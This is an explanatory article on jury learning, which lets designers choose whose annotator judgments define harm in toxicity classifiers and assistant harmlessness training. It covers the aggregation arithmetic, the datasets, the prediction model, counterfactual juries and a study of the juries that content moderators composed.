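# Jury learning and group weighting: choosing whose judgments define harm

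## How ratings become a definition of harm

Jury learning and group weighting are ways of deciding whose judgments a machine learning model follows when people disagree about what is harmful. A toxicity classifier scores online comments so that a platform can hide, remove or review the worst. A chat assistant learns to avoid responses people judge harmful in a part of its training called harmlessness training. Both systems learn what counts as harmful from annotators, people who rate examples, usually for pay. Annotators often disagree, and designers have mostly settled disagreements by majority vote among whoever they happened to recruit. Jury learning instead lets a designer choose which groups of annotators a model should follow, and in what proportion.

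### From five ratings to a classifier

One Twitter user called another "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Five annotators rated the comment on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it very toxic (3), one moderately toxic (2), one slightly toxic (1) and one not toxic at all (0).

A standard classifier needs one target per comment, so somebody has to turn the five ratings into a single label, a step called aggregation. The median rating is 2, the mean is 1.8, and the maximum is 3. A yes-or-no label depends on the cutoff the designer chooses. If "moderately toxic" and above counts as a yes, the comment is toxic by three votes to two. If only "very toxic" counts, the same five ratings make it acceptable by three to two.

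The designer then trains the model on many thousands of labeled texts until its scores come close to the labels. After training, the model can score comments no annotator saw, and the platform picks the score above which it acts. *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), calls the people behind those scores an implicit jury. Moderators rarely know who is in this jury, since they mostly work with models and datasets that other people made.

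### How a consistent minority disappears

Suppose a coded insult targets a group that makes up a fifth of all annotators. Members of the group recognize the insult and always rate it toxic, while everyone else reads it as harmless. Ten comments contain the insult, and each goes to five annotators, one of them from the group. Each comment gets one "toxic" rating and four "not toxic" ratings, so majority vote labels all ten "not toxic". The finished dataset doesn't distinguish these comments from remarks about the weather.

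Assigning annotators at random helps only a little. If a group makes up 20% of people, a random panel of five has about a 6% chance of including three or more of its members. A view that everyone in the group holds would then decide about 6% of the labels, and a model trained on them will tend to treat such a weak signal as noise.

The obvious repair is to skip the vote and train on every individual rating. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, point out why this does not suffice: training minimizes total error, and the largest group contributes most of the total. The arithmetic is short. Let the model give the coded insult a score *s*, with 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, and let it pay the squared distance to each rating. Its average error is

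0.8 × *s*² + 0.2 × (1 − *s*)²

which is smallest at *s* = 0.2. At that score the error on each majority rating is 0.04 and the error on each minority rating is 0.64, sixteen times as much. With a cutoff at 0.5 the comment stays up, just as it did under majority vote.

The score of 0.2 still shows that some people object, and a platform could lower its cutoff to catch such comments. But the lower cutoff would also catch every other comment that a fifth of annotators object to, for whatever reason. A model given only the text cannot distinguish a targeted group's unanimous judgment from scattered irritation among a fifth of annotators.

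### A dataset that keeps the dissent

Testing whether real disagreement follows such lines requires individual ratings and information about the people who gave them. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) published such a dataset in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, and several later studies reuse it. It contains 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each with five ratings from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). The researchers recruited the 17,280 annotators, all living in the United States, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each annotator also answered questions about gender, age, race, sexual orientation, politics, religion, education, parenthood and past experience of harassment.

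The task paid $1 for rating 20 comments. Five ratings for every comment make about 538,000 ratings, an average of 31 per annotator. Some people must therefore have rated far more than 20 comments, which gave them extra votes in the implicit jury even though it was carefully built.

Collecting five ratings per comment was a compromise to fit the budget. In a pilot, ten people rated each of 200 comments, and after five ratings the average for 78% of the comments had settled to within 10% of the ten-person average. This is a reasonable test if the goal is to estimate the average, but it is less reassuring about small groups. LGBTQ+ people made up 16% of the annotators, so under random assignment roughly two in five comments would have no LGBTQ+ annotator.

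The researchers favored comments likely to divide raters, because most online comments are harmless and rating them would have wasted effort. They scored a pool of 549,058 comments with the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and ran a pilot to see where people disagreed most. Agreement was lowest for comments with middling scores, at about 65% in the bands from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 0.8. The researchers drew half the final dataset from comments scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, and only 5% from those below 0.1. Disagreement would therefore be lower in a platform's ordinary traffic than in this dataset.

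All five annotators gave the same rating on just 15% of these comments. Some of the disagreement was related to annotators' identity and experience. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would call a random comment from the dataset at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ annotators as for other people, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for people who had not, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for people to whom it was not. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority raised the odds by a factor of only 1.13, and gender made no significant difference. These are averages over comments on every subject, so a trait with a small effect here could still have a large effect on comments about the group in question.

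### What a score of 0.95 leaves out

Developers normally test a classifier against majority labels, so the test leaves out the judgments of the same outvoted annotators as the training did. The usual measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, each labeled by four to ten annotators, the best published model had reached 0.95, which makes the problem look nearly solved.

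*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) replaces the majority label with the views of individual annotators. Some disagreement arises only because people misclick or change their minds, and it would be unfair to count that against a classifier. The paper therefore tries to recover each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly.

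In 100,696 cases in the Jigsaw data, someone rated the same comment more than once. If a person departs from their primary label with probability *f*, two of their ratings of one comment will conflict with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), so *f* can be calculated from the observed rate of self-contradiction. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which puts *f* at about 0.18. This value is then used to correct the split of opinion. If a share *p* of the ratings is "toxic", the estimated share of primary labels that are "toxic" is (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*), and a split of 60 to 40 becomes about 65 to 35. The correction always enlarges the majority, and it removes dissent that is no more frequent than slips would explain. The researchers then drew ten primary labels for each comment and scored the classifier against all of them.

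Gordon and colleagues applied this test to an imaginary "oracle" that always predicts the majority label correctly. Its ROC AUC was 1 on ordinary labels and 0.73 against individual views. The often repeated fall from 0.95 to 0.73 therefore compares a real model on the old test with the oracle on the new one. A real model that they trained themselves fell from 0.973 on the old test to 0.726 on the new one.

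The oracle's recall was 0.49, so it matched about half of the individual judgments that a comment was toxic. Its precision was 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the individual judgments on the comments it flagged were "not toxic." Better engineering cannot close these gaps, because the oracle already predicts the majority's label correctly every time.

The exact figure of 0.73 is less certain than the direction of the result. A second way of estimating raters' slips, which needs no repeated ratings, gave 0.81, and making no correction gave 0.70. The oracle also answers only yes or no, whereas ROC AUC rewards graded scores, so a model whose scores tracked the share of raters who object could do somewhat better than 0.73. Gordon and colleagues prefer yes-or-no decisions because a platform must either remove a comment or leave it. The same method barely reduced accuracy on two tasks with less room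 for opinion. The oracle was still 99.7% accurate at picking the right sense of an ambiguous word and 91% accurate at naming the object in a small photograph.

### From comparisons to harmlessness training

Language models learn about harm mostly from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

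In the reward model, the gap between two responses' scores represents the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap settles near 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. The minority's ratings still affect the scores at this stage, since unanimous annotators would have produced a larger gap. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward the highest-scoring response. The finished model will tend to give A much more often than 80% of the time, even though 20% of annotators preferred B, and the main restraint is a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point.

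The dissent is also harder to find afterwards. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons, so most pairs have no second opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field from October 2026, still describes alignment as often collapsing differing judgments into one preferred response or reward signal. It also warns about checking such systems against the population as a whole. If one of two equal-sized groups chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%, a model that swaps the two groups still correctly predicts 50% overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

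Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced harmlessness training in the full sense in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, a practice called red-teaming, and at each turn chose the *more harmful* of two responses. The reward model learned to score the chosen response lower. Its definition of harm came from about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, against some 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness.

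### Who the early annotators were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It wanted people alert to what different groups find offensive. For legal reasons it could not hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. It also tested how often candidates agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. This kind of screening favors people who already see harm as the researchers do.

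OpenAI's written instructions defined harmless output as causing no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and gave examples such as not denigrating members of certain groups. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first while labeling the training data, and they put harmlessness and truthfulness first only in the final evaluations. At one stage it had also asked them to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. It asked more concrete questions instead, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class.

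Anthropic gave its workers far less guidance. The red-teaming instructions asked them to get the assistant to say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things, and Bai and colleagues largely let them decide what counted, hoping that a varied crowd would judge well on average. Early in the project, though, about 20 people on Mechanical Turk had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic chose its regular workers from this group for the quality of their writing, without checking their judgments of harm. It later settled on around 30 "select" workers, half of them from Upwork, plus a larger general group that mainly did red-teaming.

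Surveys of these pools allow a rough comparison with the annotators of the toxicity dataset.

| Pool | People surveyed | Women | White | Under 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 17,280 | 52% | 71% | 52% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 | 44% | 32% | 74% |
| Bai and colleagues, general workers | 115 | 52% | 82% | 25% |
| Bai and colleagues, select workers | 28 | 46% | 68% | 46% |

OpenAI's respondents came mostly from Southeast Asia and the United States, and the largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Of Anthropic's 143 respondents, 11 identified as Black and two as Hispanic. Quite different implicit juries thus defined harm for two assistants from the same year, and few users could have known this.

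Agreement inside the pools was moderate. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers on about 63%, compared with 50% by chance. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the particular people hired. Reward models trained on four fifths of the contractors predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. So the models had not merely memorized individual tastes. But the remaining fifth had passed the same screening, so the test shows little about people whom neither vendor would have supplied.

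Laboratories now also rely on written principles and on feedback from AI models. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, and they did not claim that these were the right people. They also doubted that a model should always follow the average preference. They suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, annotators from that group might deserve more weight.

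## How jury learning predicts a chosen jury's verdict

Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving some annotators more weight, but this would be slow and expensive if every community had to recruit its own annotators. Jury learning avoids this by reusing an existing dataset. Gordon and colleagues train a single model to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate an unrated comment. A designer then chooses whose predicted ratings decide the outcome, and can change the choice later without collecting new ratings or retraining the model. Gordon and colleagues demonstrated the method on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset.

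### From twelve seats to a verdict

The designer starts with twelve empty seats, the default size of an American jury, although other sizes work too. The designer then specifies who may fill each seat. One seat might be open to any Black annotator, another to any Black LGBTQ+ woman, and another only to one particular person in the dataset. These specifications make up the jury composition, and they can use anything the annotators reported about themselves.

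For each new comment the system then works through five steps:

1. It predicts the rating that every annotator in the dataset would give.
2. It draws twelve annotators at random from those who fit the seats.
3. It averages their predicted ratings, which gives this jury's score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has 100 juries with the same composition.
5. It takes the median of the 100 scores as the verdict.

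Gordon and colleagues set the threshold between harmless and toxic at 1 on the dataset's scale of 0 to 4. For tasks with a yes-or-no answer, each jury decides by majority vote instead of averaging.

The jurors are real people, but they never see the comment or deliberate with each other. The method resembles a courtroom jury only in that a group decides instead of one person and that somebody selects the group.

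Taking the median keeps an unusual draw of jurors from swaying the verdict. Suppose five juries score a comment 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.4, and the last score is high because that jury happens to include several people whose ratings the model predicted badly. The comment would count as toxic under the mean score of 1.2, but it stays up because the median is 0.9.

The system also reports how often the juries disagreed. If 85 of the 100 juries call a comment toxic, the outcome depends little on which eligible people were drawn. But all 100 juries rely on the same prediction model, so they can agree and still be wrong if its predictions for that comment are inaccurate. The 85% is therefore not the probability that the comment is toxic, or that the jurors would really vote this way.

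### Predicting a rating for a brand-new comment

Recommender systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix, predict a person's taste from past ratings. A film service can usually draw on other viewers' ratings of the same film, but a moderation system has no ratings for a comment posted a second ago. This difficulty is known as the cold start problem. The system has to predict a juror's rating from the text of the comment and the juror's earlier ratings and survey answers.

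The model turns each of these into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar things get similar lists. The text embedding places a new comment near comments that annotators have already rated. BERTweet, a language model trained on 850 million English tweets, produces this embedding. As *BERTweet* (2020) explains, abbreviations, typing errors and hashtags can cause problems for models trained on conventional prose.

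The annotator embedding is a set of 32 numbers for each person that captures how that person differs from others with the same traits. Without it, two people with the same survey answers would always get the same prediction. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments, which is little data for estimating 32 numbers. Group embeddings partly make up for this. For example, the ratings of all Black annotators help set the numbers that represent "Black", and the model uses those numbers to make predictions for a Black annotator about whom it has little other data.

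Besides the separate effects of the text and the person, the model has to learn how the person responds to that particular text. Suppose that members of the targeted group rate the coded insult from the earlier example 3, everyone else rates it 0, and everybody rates a remark about the weather 0. A simple model might add one number for the insult and another for membership of the group. With equal numbers of ratings of each kind, its best fit predicts a rating for the insult of 2.25 from members and 0.75 from other people. It also predicts that members will rate the weather remark 0.75, although they rate it 0. Adding a third number that applies only when a member reads the insult makes all the predictions exact.

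Engineers call such a combination a feature cross. Gordon and colleagues used a Deep and Cross Network, a type of recommender model from Google that builds crosses by multiplication. Wang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *DCN V2*, give the formula for one cross layer:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*₀ ⊙ (*W*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*ₙ) + *x*ₙ

Here *x*₀ is the original input, which in jury learning is all the embeddings joined end to end, and *x*ₙ is the input to the current layer. Training sets the weights *W*ₙ and *b*ₙ. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Each layer multiplies by the original input again, so the three cross layers that Gordon and colleagues used can combine up to four features, such as a phrase, a race, a gender and an individual. An ordinary deep network captures patterns that can't be expressed as such products.

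An ordinary network could in principle learn the crosses too, but inefficiently. TensorFlow's *Deep & Cross Network (DCN)*, a tutorial for the software library that Gordon and colleagues used, gives a toy example of predicting who will click on an advertisement for a blender. People who buy both bananas and cookbooks are especially likely to click. A single cross layer with 16 adjustable numbers had a typical error of 0.0001, compared with 0.0933 for an ordinary network with 166,401 adjustable numbers. The example favors the cross layer because the tutorial's author generated the data from exactly the kind of products that such a layer computes. On real film ratings, the tutorial found nearly equal errors of 0.9326 with cross layers and 0.9350 without. The choice of network probably matters less to jury learning than the decision to give the model information about who is rating.

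Gordon and colleagues first adapted BERTweet to the task using Jigsaw's toxicity data, then trained all the parts of the model together for two passes over their own dataset. Language models of this type soon start to memorize their training examples, so the researchers then froze BERTweet and trained the rest for eight more passes. They minimized squared error, which had held the single score for the coded insult at 0.2, but this model also takes the annotator as input, so it can predict 1 for the group's members and 0 for other people.

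### How close the predictions come

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 individual ratings of 5,000 comments that it had not seen in training. They measured the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. A standard classifier, which gives each comment one score for everybody, had an MAE of 0.90 on the five-point scale. A version of the jury model with group information but no annotator embedding had an MAE of 0.81, and the full model had an MAE of 0.61.

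The standard classifier also served some groups much worse than others.

| Annotators | Number in the test | MAE, standard classifier | MAE, jury learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,262 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The baseline model's error was 35% higher for Black annotators than for Asian annotators, and jury learning reduced the difference to about 5%. These figures are averages over comments on all subjects, so they don't show whether jury learning predicts Black annotators' judgments equally well on comments about Black people, where a designer would have the most reason to put them on a jury.

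Group information accounts for 0.09 of the total improvement of 0.29, and individual information accounts for the remaining 0.20. So although the method's controls are mostly labeled with groups, more than two thirds of the gain came from learning about particular people, after the model already had their gender, race, politics and other traits.

Even the 0.09 may overstate what groups contribute. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) point out that Gordon and colleagues never tested a model with individual information alone. A person's own ratings may already contain whatever the group labels would add. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this with a different kind of model on 5,002 annotators from the same dataset. They gave each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared language model. They then added layers for groups defined by gender,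 age, education or sexual orientation, and as a control they assigned people to these groups at random. Neither real nor random groups improved the predictions by a statistically significant amount. For male annotators, the score (macro F1, which weighs success on toxic and non-toxic ratings equally) was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones.

Orlikowski and colleagues got that result by testing one trait at a time, and they expect groups to matter more on comments that mention those groups. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, later found on the same data that combining many traits does improve predictions. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, found that jury learning was often among the second-best methods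 on five datasets but did much worse on this one. Only 40% of annotators in their split appeared in both training and test data, so the model may often have lacked a personal record to work from. Jurors in the original method always come from the dataset, so they have such a record.

It is also unclear what the model learns about individuals. Some people rate nearly everything a point higher than others do. Gordon and colleagues note that Kumar and colleagues had already made a standard classifier far more accurate by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each annotator. Adjusting for a strict annotator in this way lowers the MAE, but it raises that person's predicted rating for the weather remark as much as for the coded insult. A designer who seats members of a targeted group wants the model to predict which comments they object to, and an overall MAE doesn't separate this from general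 strictness.

A platform would act on the whole jury's score. The dataset has no comments with twelve ratings, so Gordon and colleagues used 550 comments with ten ratings each. They treated each comment's ten annotators as its jury and compared the average predicted rating with the average real one. The MAE was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Jury scores are easier to predict than individual ratings because a prediction that is too high for one juror partly cancels one that is too low for another.

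Jury learning thus predicted even an ordinary average better than a classifier built to predict it. With only ten raters, the average depends noticeably on who they are, and only the jury model had this information. The advantage should shrink with larger panels, in which individual differences even out. The test used whoever happened to rate each comment, so it did not check predictions for a deliberately composed jury, such as six Black women and six conservatives, against what twelve such people would say.

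### Juries that change with the topic

The model predicts a rating for every annotator, so the jury's composition can change from comment to comment. Gordon and colleagues call juries that vary this way conditional juries. In their example, six seats stay the same and the other six depend on the text. Those six go to women if a tweet contains the hashtag "#metoo" and to Black annotators if it contains "#blm". The researchers also suggest sorting comments by topic automatically. In a fictional scenario they describe, a news site's owner and her community agree to assign four seats by the section where a comment appears, so comments on articles about women's rights get four extra women on the jury.

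With a conditional jury, the verdict also depends on a judgment about the comment's topic. Suppose the six permanent jurors have an average predicted rating of 0.8 and the six women who would join them average 1.4. The jury's score is then 1.1, and the comment counts as toxic. If the rule misses the topic and fills the other six seats with people like the permanent jurors, the score is 0.8. A missing hashtag could be enough to cause this, and coded insults rarely include a hashtag that reveals them. Even when the rule detects the topic, it doesn't identify who is under attack. A tweet with "#metoo" may insult women, accuse a man, or link to a news report, and the rule seats the same six women in all three cases.

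### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

Gordon and colleagues use a counterfactual jury to show a user whose comment was removed how different the jury would have had to be for the comment to stay. Of the possible juries that would reach the opposite verdict, the counterfactual jury is the one closest in composition to the current jury.

Let *p*ₖ be the number of seats that group *k* holds now, *q*ₖ the number it would hold in the new jury, and *s*ₖ the rating predicted for the group. If the current jury finds a comment harmless, the program looks for the seats *q*ₖ that minimize

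Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

under three conditions: the new seats add up to 12, no group has fewer than zero, and the new average Σₖ *q*ₖ*s*ₖ / 12 is greater than 1. All seats are whole numbers.

Take four groups, A to D, with these predicted ratings:

| Group | Predicted rating | Seats now | Seats in the counterfactual jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
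| Average of the jury | | 0.93 | 1.02 |

With the current seats, the average is (2 × 1.6 + 2 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6) / 12 = 11.2 / 12, or 0.93, so the comment is not toxic. Moving one seat from D to A adds 1.0 to the sum, which raises the average to 12.2 / 12, or 1.02, and makes the comment toxic. The squared changes in seat counts add up to 1² + 1² = 2, the smallest total possible for any change.

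No other single-seat move clearly reverses the verdict. Moving a seat from D to B adds only 0.6 to the sum, which has to rise by more than 0.8. Moving one from C to A adds exactly 0.8 and brings the average to exactly 1. Whether that reverses the verdict depends on whether an average of 1 counts as toxic. Gordon and colleagues' formula requires an average above 1, but they counted a score of exactly 1 as toxic when they tested juries composed by moderators.

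Squaring the differences also makes a change count as smaller when it is spread over several groups, so the program tends to spread changes out. Moving two seats from D to A gives a total of 2² + 2² = 8. Taking one seat each from C and D and giving one each to A and B also moves two seats, but the total is only 4. Four groups can share twelve seats in only 455 ways, so a computer can try them all here. Finding the best answer for larger juries with many groups requires special software.

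A counterfactual jury shows the user whose judgment decided the verdict, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. It can also make the result look more exact than it is. The two averages in the example differ by 0.08, but predicted jury scores were off by an average of 0.27 in the test with ten-person juries. If changing one seat can reverse the verdict, the score is close to the threshold, and the model cannot reliably predict which verdict a real jury would reach.

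The verdict also depends on which jurors are drawn. Suppose the predicted ratings of people within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8. The scores of twelve-person juries with the same composition would then have a standard deviation of about 0.23. Changing the composition flips the official verdict, but it raises the share of juries that would call the comment toxic by only 14 percentage points, from about 39% to about 53%.

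### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's view from their group's average. Even if LGBTQ+ annotators rate a joke as more toxic on average, a particular LGBTQ+ annotator may not. Jury learning is open to the charge of committing this fallacy because a designer who reserves three seats for a group seems to assume that its members share a view that any three of them can represent.

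Gordon and colleagues considered modeling each group as one representative voice but rejected the idea because members of a group differ. Their model predicts each person's judgment separately, and its annotator embedding captures how that person differs from others in their groups. The interface shows where each juror falls within the full range of predictions for the group, lists the juror's past ratings, and reports how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently.

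The drop in MAE from 0.81 to 0.61 is evidence that the model doesn't treat members of a group as interchangeable, which is a good answer to the charge that it stereotypes individuals. But Gordon and colleagues concede that reducing 100 juries to a single verdict could still encourage this fallacy.

The difficulty is that the method predicts each person's judgment separately but usually reaches nearly the same verdict as if it had given each group a single score. The system fills each seat at random from a group, so the 100 scores cluster around the average of the groups' mean predictions, weighted by each group's share of the seats, and their median is usually close to that average. The formula for counterfactual juries represents each group directly by one number, *s*ₖ.

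If every seat on a jury goes to one large group, the model might predict a rating of 1.2 for every member, or it might predict 0 for 60% of them and 3 for the other 40%, which also averages 1.2. The verdict is about 1.2 in both cases, so the comment counts as toxic, even though most members of the divided group see nothing wrong with it. The interface would show the split, because more than a fifth of the juries drawn from the divided group would score the comment below 1, and none of those from the united group would. A moderator who looks at the display can take this into account, but a platform that runs the method automatically on millions of comments will mostly use the verdict.

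The reply also leaves open why seats should go to groups at all. If the purpose is to include a certain way of judging, group membership is an imprecise way to select for it, since knowing people's groups reduced the error in predicting their ratings by only a tenth. A designer who wants jurors that recognize coded insults could look for annotators who have recognized them before, whatever their background. The method allows this, because seats can go to named individuals, but the designer then needs a defensible reason for picking these people over others, since choosing them for their past ratings comes close to choosing the verdict.

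Group seats make more sense if their purpose is to give people affected by a comment a share in the decision. A group would then be entitled to its seats even if its members disagreed. But an average may be a poor way to use those seats, because it hides disagreement that separate jurors could have expressed.

### Small groups and shared errors

Seats for intersectional identities, such as Black LGBTQ+ women, answer part of the objection that groups are too coarse, but there may be too few annotators to fill them. Xu and colleagues count about 2,500 combinations of six traits among the roughly 17,000 annotators in this dataset, an average of seven people per combination. Since some combinations are common, many others must have only a few members. The interface rejects a composition that the dataset has too few people to fill and prompts the designer to collect more data. When moderators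 composed juries, Gordon and colleagues had to drop an average of 4% of the requested seats for lack of annotators.

A group can have enough members to fill its seats but too few for the median to limit the effect of one badly predicted person. If two seats go to a group with five members, each member sits on 40% of the juries, so one badly predicted person affects about 40 of the 100 scores. In a group of a thousand, that person would rarely be selected.

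Predictions are also more likely to be wrong for members of such groups. When there is little data on a person, the model relies on data from people who seem similar, and Gordon and colleagues warn that it may do this too much and erase a distinctive view. The designer would then believe that the jury includes this view when the prediction actually reflects the view of a larger group. They reported accuracy for only two intersectional identities. One of these, conservative Hispanic men, had 54 members in the test. Annotators averaged about two test ratings each, so the accuracy estimate for these men rests on roughly 120 ratings.

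Resampling cannot remove an error that affects a whole group. In the example with groups A to D, suppose members of A would really rate the comment 2.1 on average, but the model predicts 1.6 because it fails to detect an allusion they would catch. The original jury scores 0.93 with the predicted ratings, but would have scored 1.02 and found the comment toxic with the true ones. Each of the 100 juries includes two jurors from A, so every score, and therefore the median, is about 0.08 too low. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is more robust to errors about a small number of jurors than to systematic errors.

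The reported figures suggest that the model's predictions for different jurors share some errors. If the errors in predicting individual ratings were independent, averaging ten of them would reduce an MAE of 0.61 to about 0.19. The MAE for ten-person juries was 0.27. This calculation is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of comments, but it implies that an error of about 0.2 would remain however many jurors the designer added. Some of the shared error may come from the text embedding, which is the same for every juror. If BERTweet represents a coded insult much as it does harmless remarks, the model has little basis for predicting that anyone will object to it. The first round of training, on Jigsaw's data, may contribute, since it shaped the embedding with another pool of annotators' judgments before the model was trained on the jurors' own ratings.

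Gordon and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each group, letting affected people audit the predictions, and developing training methods that aim for good performance in every subgroup rather than on average. Such an audit needs new ratings from group members on the kinds of comments that concern them. A designer could start with comments where one seat decides the verdict, because even a small shared error changes the outcome there.

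## What moderators chose when they composed juries

Jury learning lets whoever runs the classifier choose the makeup of the jury. To see what such people would choose, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 content moderators to fill a twelve-seat jury for an imaginary social media site called YourPlatform. Seventeen of them moderated communities on the chat service Discord, five on Reddit and two on the streaming site Twitch, and some moderated on more than one. Each earned $40 for a 30- to 45-minute online survey.

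The researchers described two algorithms to the moderators, a standard classifier trained on majority labels and one based on juries, and said that YourPlatform was considering both. Each moderator then saw one of five sets of sample comments from Kumar and colleagues' dataset, chosen to vary in toxicity and in how much annotators disagreed. A simple form offered seven options for a juror's race, four for gender and four for political affiliation. Two moderators used "Other" to mean "anyone", although the system would have looked for annotators who described themselves as "Other". The researchers dropped these two juries and analyzed the remaining 16.

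### Nine seats out of twelve

The implicit jury in the dataset was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the implicit jury's share of non-White jurors, or about nine seats out of twelve instead of three. The share of non-binary jurors rose by a factor of 31.5. An increase that large is possible only because they made up at most 3.2% of the implicit jury, so one or two seats greatly increase their share.

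The moderators' juries had more non-binary jurors than the dataset and smaller shares of both men and women, even though Gordon and colleagues cite women, who are frequent targets of harassment, as an example of people who might deserve more seats. The shares of liberals and conservatives stayed roughly the same. On average, 10.3 of the 12 jurors had at least one trait that the researchers classed as "non-majority", but that category is broad. It includes political independents, whom the dataset had oversampled, so a White man with no party preference counts as non-majority.

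The form may have produced some of this diversity. Someone who gave each of the seven racial options the same number of seats would get a jury that was 86% non-White, or 3.3 times the non-White share of the implicit jury. The moderators' figure of 2.9 is close to that. Giving other moderators a form with fewer racial categories, or one already filled in with the dataset's proportions, would show how much the layout affects their choices.

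One researcher sorted the moderators' written explanations into themes. A moderator could mention several.

| Question | Theme | Moderators (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| How they composed the jury | Diversity, equal representation or fairness | 13 |
| | Priority for groups targeted in the sample comments | 10 |
| | More seats for minority groups | 4 |
| | Fewer seats for groups that may harm minorities | 1 |
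| What they expected to change | Minority views would count for more | 8 |
| | More comments would be rated toxic | 6 |
| Why a group got more or less voice | Its experience or knowledge of the issues | 7 |
| | Its marginalization or past harm | 6 |
| | The sample comments targeted it | 4 |
| | It would find toxic what other groups find toxic | 3 |

At least seven moderators must have named both equal representation and priority for targeted groups, and these aims can conflict. In the earlier example, members of the targeted group understand the coded insult and rate it 3, while everyone else rates it 0. The group needs four of the twelve seats to raise the average to 1, the threshold for toxicity. The moderators' juries included 5.7 racial categories on average, so about nine non-White seats were split among nearly five groups, or roughly two seats each. With two seats, the insult scores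 0.5 and stays up, even if the jury is far more diverse than the dataset.

Conditional juries, whose membership changes with the topic, could serve both aims, but the form was for a single jury. Ten moderators prioritized the groups attacked in their sample comments, so they might well have composed different juries after seeing a different sample.

### What the 14% measures

After the survey, the researchers had the model predict each jury's verdicts and compared them with the decisions of a standard classifier. On average, 13.6% of the decisions changed, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across moderators. Mitchell Gordon, the study's lead author, told Stanford HAI that this was a lot, and that changes in edge cases could make a big difference to a forum.

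A changed decision isn't necessarily a better one. Gordon and colleagues don't report how many comments changed from acceptable to toxic and how many changed the other way, so it is unclear whether the six moderators who expected more toxic verdicts were right. The share of changed decisions would probably be lower on a platform's ordinary traffic, where people disagree about fewer comments.

The larger problem is that the comparison changes two things at once, because the moderators' juries differ in composition from the implicit jury and jury learning uses a different model from the standard classifier. The missing control is the jury model with seats filled in the dataset's proportions. Three invented comments, again with a threshold of 1, show why this control matters.

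| Comment | Standard classifier | Jury model, dataset's proportions | Jury model, moderator's jury | Counted as changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | No |

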